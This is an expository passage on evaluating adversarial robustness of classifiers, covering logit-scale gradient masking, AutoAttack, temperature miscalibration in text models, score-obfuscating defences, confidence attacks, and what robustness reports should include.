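Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

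Rescaling the logits does not change the true robust accuracy, so any difference between the measured figures comes from the attack. On the full test set, the original network had 81.30% accuracy on clean images, 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had published 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on an attack that failed in this way.

### A loss that ignores scale

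Croce and Hein proposed a loss, the difference of logits ratio, that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant or have the same number added to them:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the true-class margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. For the cat photo with logits (6, 4, 1, 0), the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If the logits are ten times as large, it is −20/50, which is still −0.4. The loss needs at least three classes.

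The simpler Carlini-Wagner loss, the negative of the true-class margin, also avoids the softmax. Its value changes with the scale of the logits, but multiplying a gradient by an ordinary positive constant doesn't change its signs. This loss worked slightly better than the ratio on Atzmon and colleagues' network, but across all the networks in Croce and Hein's comparison it was up to 21 percentage points worse and at most 5 points better.

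AutoAttack uses the ratio in one of its four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size hasn't changed recently. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it.

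### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 networks without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. The remaining network's robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

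Four CIFAR-10 networks show how differently the attacks can perform. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031:

| Network | Clean images | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
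| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Changing the loss made little difference for the first network. For the third, it turned apparent robustness of 89.5% into none at all.

The last network's problem is instead that its scores jump abruptly as the pixels change, so gradients are a poor guide at any logit scale. FAB flipped no images, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did best. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack cut accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, well below AutoAttack's figure. The 13 large drops are therefore evidence of weak evaluations in general, and only some of them come from large logits.

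### Changing only the temperature of a text classifier

Attacks on text also depend on changes in the model's probabilities. TextFooler, for example, replaces words with similar ones and uses the resulting changes in probability to choose replacements. If the probability hardly changes, the attack can't distinguish useful replacements from useless ones.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested this on DeBERTa, a transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers changed only the temperature of the trained model. They then let the attacker recalibrate a copy of the model by fitting a new temperature on labelled validation texts. The attacker searched for adversarial texts on that copy and tried them on the original model. DeepWordBug, the second attack in the table, alters individual characters.

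| Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | not needed | 20.11% | not needed |
| Same model, made overconfident | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| Same model, made underconfident | 88.96% | 20.98% | 21.89% | 32.18% | 31.52% |
| Trained with the DDi method | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |

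Making the model overconfident tripled its accuracy under the TextFooler attack, and recalibration removed the whole gain. Average confidence on clean reviews had risen only from 97.1% to 99.98%, so a small change in average confidence can accompany a large change in how well an attack works.

Extreme underconfidence also hindered the attacks, because with an average confidence of 50.00007% the probabilities again barely moved. Ordinary recalibration didn't help, so the researchers searched for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.82%.

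The last row shows that developers can make a model look robust without meaning to. DDi is a form of adversarial training, and its apparent gain in robustness came from a step that normalises gradients during training and makes the model extremely confident. Adding the same step to ordinary training raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 47.2%, but recalibration cut it to 18.8%.

Training at a high temperature did produce a gain that remained after recalibration. At a training temperature of 200, recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. This is better evidence of a real improvement, though the researchers tested only a few of the existing attacks. They recommend including temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation.

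### Defences that alter the returned scores

An attacker who can only send images to an online service can't compute gradients but can use the scores it returns. Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that reduce the correct class's lead. The service can mislead the attacker by altering the scores it returns without changing the predicted class.

An early defence of this type, AAA, reverses the order of the leads within fixed intervals. With intervals of length 4, AAA reports a true lead of 3 as 1 and a true lead of 1 as 3, so a step towards the boundary looks like a step away from it. An attacker can look for larger reported leads instead. To prevent this, a later version of AAA makes the reported lead rise with the true lead in some stretches and fall in others.

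*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defeated the later version with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. The paper proposes a replacement that breaks the relationship between true and returned leads into many short, disconnected pieces, so that an attack can't rely on either direction for long. The replacement doesn't change the decision boundary, and the paper notes that it makes no difference against attacks that use only the predicted labels.

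*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends a model by multiplying all its logits by a new random number for every query, for example one between 0.5 and 1,000. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255, this cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43% without changing any predicted label. The success rate rose to 73% when the attacker averaged the scores from 100 queries at each step.

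Dashtbani and colleagues say the defence has limited effect on attacks that use only labels, gives no certified guarantee, and could fail against an attacker who repeats queries often enough. It also makes the network's confidence less useful to honest users, raising the calibration error from 2.7% to 4.5%. But attack success rises only slightly with larger query budgets, and they interpret this as a sign of genuine robustness. That conclusion is too strong, because every adversarial image for the undefended network still works on the defended one.

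An attacker could also get around the defence under Dashtbani and colleagues' own threat model, which lets the attacker see the scaled logits. A random multiplier cancels out of Croce and Hein's ratio. For the cat photo, the service would return the logits $(6m, 4m, m, 0)$, which give a ratio of −0.4 for every $m$. The attacker could therefore guide Square Attack with the ratio, without averaging, but Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this. If the service returned only probabilities, large multipliers would make those of the losing classes round to zero, and the ratio would often be impossible to recover.

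### Signs that an evaluation needs repeating

Several patterns in a model's outputs or attack results suggest that the attack failed:

- Accuracy under a cross-entropy attack is almost the same as clean accuracy.
- Many clean images have a confidence of exactly 1, or many entries in their gradients are exactly zero.
- The true-class margin stays flat from the first step of the attack to the last.
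- Very different step sizes give the same result. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, six versions of PGD, with step sizes from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget, all left exactly 78.94% accuracy.
- Dividing the logits by a constant changes robust accuracy.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them, as Square Attack did on three of the four networks in the table.

Another way to check an attack is to run it with a very large budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give every image the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, cannot exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy at that budget is higher, the attack has missed perturbations that flip correctly classified images.

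These checks are an easy way to catch a bad evaluation, but passing them doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. The next step is to try a different loss and a different kind of attack.

### Recent proposals for better audits

Yu and colleagues propose building the rescaling into the attack. An earlier version of their loss divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, so the gap becomes 1 before the softmax. The 2025 version recalculates the divisor at every step to make the most important part of the gradient as large as possible. For a two-class model whose prediction hasn't yet flipped, this sets the gap to about 1.28, so a gap of 40 would be divided by about 31.

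With 100 steps of PGD on Atzmon and colleagues' network, the new loss lowered measured robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Overestimates of robustness this large therefore seem rare among well-known robust networks, but even a few points can change which of two defences looks better.

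Rescaling also doesn't fix every weak attack. On a network trained with Ding and colleagues' method, an attack using the new loss reduced accuracy to 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that an average over ordinary test images hides the weakest cases. Their audit creates such cases during training:

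1. Use a reference model to estimate each training image's margin after an attack, by subtracting the budget times the $\ell_1$ norm of the margin's gradient from the clean margin.
2. Take the images with the lowest estimates, for example 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the reference model's highest-scoring wrong class. These are the canaries.
3. Train the model with the defence under test, and keep the canaries that it has learned to give the wrong label.
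4. Attack each of these canaries to restore its original label within the budget.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and a budget of 8/255, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The canary attack restored the original label in 91.10% of cases.

The gap doesn't mean that the usual robust accuracy was wrong. The audit selects images likely to be near a boundary and trains the model to give them labels that conflict with what it learns from similar images, so restoring the correct label is probably easier than pushing an ordinary image into a wrong class. Standard robust accuracy also stayed largely unchanged when Jung and Szyller added the canaries.

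The audit is better suited to comparing how defences behave in difficult cases. Because its attack is targeted, large logits alone shouldn't make the gradient vanish before the attack succeeds. But the audit uses only one attack of 20 steps, so a low recovery rate could still mean that the search failed.

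## What top-1 accuracy leaves out

Even if an attack finds every image that can be flipped within the perturbation limit, robust accuracy gives only the fraction of images whose correct class remains the most probable. It doesn't show how much larger a perturbation would be needed to flip those images, how else the output probabilities changed, or which classes account for the errors.

### Clean accuracy and the decision boundary

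Clean accuracy measures the share of images on the correct side of the decision boundary, regardless of how far they are from it. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with and without Xu and co-authors' method for increasing the input margin. They tried many training settings and kept two versions of the margin-trained network, one with the best clean accuracy and one with the best accuracy under attack. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

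| Training of the VGG-16 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% |
| Margin training, settings chosen for clean accuracy | 84.9% | 0.01% |
| Margin training, settings chosen for robust accuracy | 72.8% | 33.2% |

Choosing the settings by clean accuracy lost all the robustness the method could provide. Low clean accuracy isn't a sign of robustness either. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. The model's clean accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training, but it classified only 0.01% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Training on PGD images instead gave 82.0% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack.

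These are mid-sized networks, and the best robust models do better. Xu and co-authors' own larger network reached 63.9% robust accuracy in Ngnawé and colleagues' comparison. Xu and co-authors also used 10 million synthetic training images, which Brooks and co-authors left out to isolate the effect of the method.

### One budget is one point on a curve

An image counts towards robust accuracy at a budget ε if the model classifies it correctly and its input margin is larger than ε. For $N$ test images, robust accuracy is therefore

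$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : \hat y(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ d_{\text{in}}(x_i) > \varepsilon \,\right\}$$

where # counts the images that meet both conditions. Ngnawé and colleagues used this relation to check their estimated distances against AutoAttack. At a budget of zero the formula gives clean accuracy. Plotting it against the budget gives a robustness curve, which can only fall or stay level, and a published figure for 8/255 is one point on it.

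Suppose two models classify the same ten images correctly. On model A, four flip at 1/255 and the other six at 9/255. On model B, four flip at 7/255 and the other six at 20/255.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 60% |

Models A and B have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy at 8/255, but B has higher robust accuracy at the other two budgets. Most of A's success at 8/255 is also fragile, because raising the budget to 9/255 would flip all six remaining images.

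The area under the curve equals the average input margin, if misclassified images count as zero. It is 5.8/255 for A and 14.8/255 for B. But the area can't replace the curve, because curves can cross, and then which model is more robust depends on how large a change the attacker can make. A third model on which all ten images flip at 7/255 would have a larger average margin than A. Its accuracy would be 100% at a budget of 4/255, compared with 60% for A, but 0% at 8/255, where A's would still be 60%.

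### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can make a classifier's confidence unreliable without changing any of its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this by moving correctly classified images towards the decision boundary and misclassified images away from it. Their attack uses the signs of the confidence gradient to take one step that lowers confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image.

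The damage is measured by the error rate among the predictions a user would accept if they accepted only the most confident ones. This rate depends on the share accepted, so it is averaged over all possible shares. The table gives this average for EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, when the attacker has full access to the network.

| Budget | Same budget on the 8-bit scale | Top-1 accuracy | Average error among accepted predictions |
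|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.67% | 6.9% |
| 0.00005 | 0.01/255 | 77.67% | 8.1% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13/255 | 77.67% | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 1.3/255 | 77.67% | 55.3% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the average error would equal the overall error rate of 22.3%. The worst possible confidence ranking puts every wrong prediction above every right one. With an overall error rate $e$, its average error is $e(1 + \ln(1/e))$, which is 55.8% here. Under the largest attack, the average error was within half a percentage point of this maximum, and almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

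Such small changes are enough because the attack doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. It can also partly succeed, since each wrong prediction that moves above a right one does some harm. The smallest budgets are partly theoretical, however, because a change of less than half a pixel-value step is rounded away when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image. Someone who can only submit image files would therefore need at least the largest budget in the table.

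The attacker also needs to know which predictions are wrong, or to have another model to estimate this. With ten ResNet-50s as stand-ins for the target and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the average error rose from 6.9% to 30.1% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 7.0% to 45.7% for another ResNet-50. Both final error rates are worse than a random ranking would produce.

Galil and El-Yaniv's results are more mixed than their conclusion that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. An EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial images had an average error of 14.5% at a budget of 0.0005, half that of the ordinary network, but the advantage vanished at 0.005. The training method they tested, AdvProp, uses adversarial images mainly to improve clean accuracy, so networks trained for robustness might resist attacks better. Averaging the probabilities of ten ResNet-50s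 also halved the average error at 0.0005, but lowered it only from 55.5% to 51.1% at 0.005.

Obadinma measured the effect on calibration instead. The strongest of the study's four attacks lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. It builds on Square Attack's random search and needs only the model's output scores. On a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606 and lowered average confidence from 91.6% to 50.2%, using a median of about 42 queries per image.

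In theory, the damage could be greater. With $K$ classes, the confidence of a prediction cannot fall below $1/K$ without a flip, so the largest possible gap is $1 - 1/K$ for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. With accuracy $q$, the calibration error is then at most

$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

This is 0.99 for the ResNet-50. The search ran for a limited number of steps, so 0.606 doesn't mean that the network resisted.

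Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, Obadinma needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by at least 10 percentage points and 36.5 to raise it close to 100%. The softmax explains at least part of the difference. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 90% to 78%, the average after the confidence-lowering attack, requires a change of 0.9 in the logit margin. Raising it from 90% to 99% requires a change of 2.4.

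### What happens to systems that rely on confidence

Many systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is high enough and send the rest to a person. An attack that lowers the confidence of correct predictions sends reviewers many cases the system could have handled. An attack that raises the confidence of wrong predictions lets errors through without review. Top-1 accuracy stays the same in both cases, so monitoring accuracy alone will not reveal either attack.

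Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker can make the lender fail without changing any predicted label, by making the model more confident about applicants it wrongly expects to repay than about those it correctly expects to.

A network that learns when to abstain is vulnerable too. SelectiveNet has a separate output for accepting or rejecting each prediction. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Galil and El-Yaniv then attacked its softmax probabilities with a budget of 0.005. With the same share of images accepted, the error rate rose to 8.29%, while accuracy over all images stayed at 93.54%.

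People can be misled in the same way. Obadinma cites user studies in which high confidence made people more willing to rely on a model, and a few confident mistakes damaged their trust.

These attacks were hard for existing detectors to catch. On CIFAR-100, a detector that examines an image's frequency spectrum separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 when the attack lowered confidence and to 0.52 when the attack raised confidence. A detector based on distances between internal features did better, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.78 respectively.

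Recalibrating the model beforehand didn't help. With temperature scaling, calibration error after the strongest attack was still 0.643. Compression scaling, a defence that Obadinma proposes, cut it to 0.218 by moving low confidences into a higher and narrower range. This works on average because most predictions are correct. But it raises the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions alike, so it can remove much of the calibration error without restoring the confidence ranking that a system needs to abstain on the images it is likely to get wrong.

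A stronger response is to certify the confidence itself. Kumar and co-authors (2020) did this, according to Obadinma, for smoothed classifiers, which average the output over many noisy copies of an image. Emde and co-authors (2023) extended the idea to calibration. If each image's confidence can move only within a known range, one can bound the worst calibration error that these changes could cause together.

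Obadinma applied Kumar and co-authors' method to images attacked to raise or lower confidence, and the guaranteed lower limit on confidence did not differ significantly from that of the original images. However, smoothing reduced the classifier's accuracy, and the method is slow because it uses many noisy copies of each image. Like certificates for labels, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network's confidence can still be attacked.

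### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one harmful perturbation exists within the budget. Probabilistic robustness, which Zhang and his co-authors credit to Webb and co-authors (2018), instead measures how often random perturbations leave the correct class ahead:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim p}\left(z_y(x+\delta) > \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x+\delta)\right)$$

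Here $p$ is the chosen distribution of the perturbation δ, such as Gaussian noise. The result depends on that choice, just as robust accuracy depends on the norm and the budget.

Zhang and his co-authors estimated this probability for CIFAR-10 networks from 100 noisy copies of each image. The table shows four of their ResNet-18s. The noise scales of 0.1 and 0.2 are about three and six times the PGD budget of 8/255.

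| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness to noise, scale 0.1 | Robustness to noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 87.2% | 0.01% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Several of the noise figures are higher than clean accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. They aren't directly comparable with the figures in the PGD column, which also include images the network misclassified before any perturbation.

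The second row shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. That network kept the right label on 88.9% of the noisy copies, yet PGD made it misclassify practically every image with a much smaller perturbation budget. It would be a better choice than the ordinary network for images from a poor camera sensor, but it would offer no extra protection against an attacker.

The last row shows results for the paper's new method. Compared with training on PGD images, it was slightly more robust to noise but scored 13 percentage points lower under PGD. Zhang and his co-authors generate the training images with a partly random search and give less weight to those with the highest loss. They attribute the better noise results to this weighting, which should keep the network from concentrating on extreme cases.

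That explanation is doubtful. An image with loss $L$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-0.001L}$, so an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Removing the weighting lowered this ResNet-18's PGD accuracy from 32.5% to 32.2% and its robustness at the larger noise scale from 80.6% to 79.8%. Most of the trade-off must therefore come from how the method generates images.

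Output probabilities do provide a simple guarantee about noise. When a wrong class ties with the correct class or beats it, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, and the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If a share $s$ of the noisy copies flip, the average loss over all the copies is at least 0.69$s$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[-\log p_y(x + \delta)\right]}{\ln 2}$$

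An average loss of 0.07 thus guarantees that no more than about 10% of copies flip. Zhang et al. prove a bound of this kind to justify their training method. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a low loss, however. If the correct class has a probability of 51% on every noisy copy, none of them flip, but the average loss is 0.67, and the bound guarantees only that about 3% of copies keep the correct label.

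As with robustness curves, the ranking of two models can depend on the noise scale. On CIFAR-100, a larger network trained on PGD images scored higher than one trained with TRADES at a scale of 0.1 (92.1% against 90.6%) but lower at 0.2 (59.0% against 62.0%).

### Correct but fragile answers

A prediction can stay correct under a perturbation and still be close to flipping. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in CLIP and in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They set a buffer γ for the true-class margin and recorded which classes received the probability when the margin was below γ.

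Suppose the buffer is 1 and a model gives the correct answer 50%, one wrong answer 45% and another 5%. The margin is only ln(50/45), or 0.11, so the method records 0.45 for the first wrong answer and 0.05 for the second. A prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% has a margin of 2.9 and contributes almost nothing. In practice, the cut-off is gradual. Averaging the records for each correct class gives a matrix whose entry for correct class $j$ and wrong class $i$ is

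$$M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\gamma - m(x')}{\kappa}\right) p_i(x') \;\middle|\; y = j\right]$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed input, $m$ is the true-class margin, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ sets how gradual the cut-off is. The largest column total identifies the class that loses the most probability in fragile or wrong predictions.

Li and colleagues add a penalty on this matrix to existing training methods. They tested it on three language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using typing errors, distracting text and format changes as perturbations. The largest column total fell in all 18 comparisons, and accuracy on the worst class rose in 16. The clearest case was Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, where worst-class accuracy rose from 26.7% to 36.1% and clean accuracy from 68.7% to 71.7%. Many of the other gains were smaller than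 the variation between training runs.

A class in these tests is presumably an answer position, such as "B", because the content of the options changes with every question. If so, the matrix shows drift towards a particular position, but not which ideas the model confuses.

For CLIP, the classes are real categories, and the results without the penalty show how much an average can hide. Li and colleagues adapted the model to each dataset with 16 training images per class, then attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of only 1/255.

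| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, worst class | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.0% | 42.2% | 64.6% | 5.2% |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 89.5% | 54.0% | 20.3% | 0% |
| DTD (textures) | 67.6% | 28.7% | 22.7% | 0% |

The classifier almost never correctly labeled attacked images of at least one kind of object, even though its accuracy under attack averaged 64.6%. The lowest of about a hundred class accuracies is bound to be extreme, and this one varied by about 4 points between runs, but these effects are much too small to explain the gap.

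The penalty reduced the largest column total on all three datasets but barely improved accuracy on the worst class, which stayed at zero for textures, reached only 0.3% for pets and did not improve for objects. Lowering the probability of wrong classes doesn't correct a prediction unless the correct class becomes the most probable again.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the largest column total for new data, but the bound is too loose to be useful with so few images. With 100 classes and 16 images per class, one term of the bound exceeds 140, while the column total cannot exceed 1.

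### Near misses and complete displacement

Top-1 accuracy treats a correct class in second place the same as one in 900th place. Top-$k$ accuracy, the share of inputs whose correct class is among the $k$ highest-scoring, separates these cases. It has its own margin:

$$z_y(x) - z_{[k]}(x)$$

where $z_{[k]}$ is the $k$th-highest logit among the other classes. For $k = 1$ this is the true-class margin. The attacked cat photo with logits of 4, 6, 1 and 0 for cat, dog, fox and owl has a true-class margin of −2, but its top-2 margin is 3. An attacker who wanted to remove "cat" from the top two would still have a long way to go.

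On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy can remain perfect when top-1 accuracy is zero. In tests by Mopuri and his co-authors, DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place, so every flipped image would still have counted as correct under a top-5 rule. DeepFool stops as soon as the top label changes, so this result reflects its stopping point more than the networks' robustness. Measuring top-5 robustness without overestimating it requires an attack designed to push the correct class below fifth place.

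How useful a near miss is depends on the application. A photo search that shows five suggestions still works if the right one is second, but a car that brakes according to the top class gains nothing from a correct second guess. The number of classes also matters. Five classes picked at random include the right one 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but only 0.5% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

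### The case for top-1 robust accuracy

Top-1 robust accuracy should be the main figure because it is based on the predicted class, which most attackers want to change and most users act on. Unlike logit margins, it also lets developers compare networks that were tested with the same images, norm, budget and attack.

The true value also stays the same when a developer changes the temperature, although a badly chosen attack can make the measured value change. Confidence, entropy and calibration error all change with temperature, so a developer could improve any of them without making images harder to flip.

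A drop in top-1 accuracy under attack is also clear evidence of vulnerability. If an attack finds a valid perturbation that changes an image's label, no later test can reverse that finding. A small change in average probability is harder to interpret.

### What to report beside it

A robustness report gives a much fuller picture if it also includes:

- **The curve:** clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several budgets, some smaller and some larger than the usual one, with the norm.
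- **The attack:** its name, loss, number of steps and number of restarts. One of Brooks and his co-authors' networks scored 49.3% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.13% under AutoAttack.
- **The margins:** the median and a low percentile of the true-class margin before and after the attack, for comparisons within one network.
- **The weakest class:** its robust accuracy and the number of test images behind that figure.
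- **Confidence:** for any system that acts or abstains on it, the error rate among accepted predictions, both on clean images and under an attack that targets confidence.
- **Random noise:** probabilistic robustness, with the type and scale of the noise, in a separate column from robust accuracy.
- **Rank:** where there are many classes, top-5 accuracy under an attack designed to lower it.
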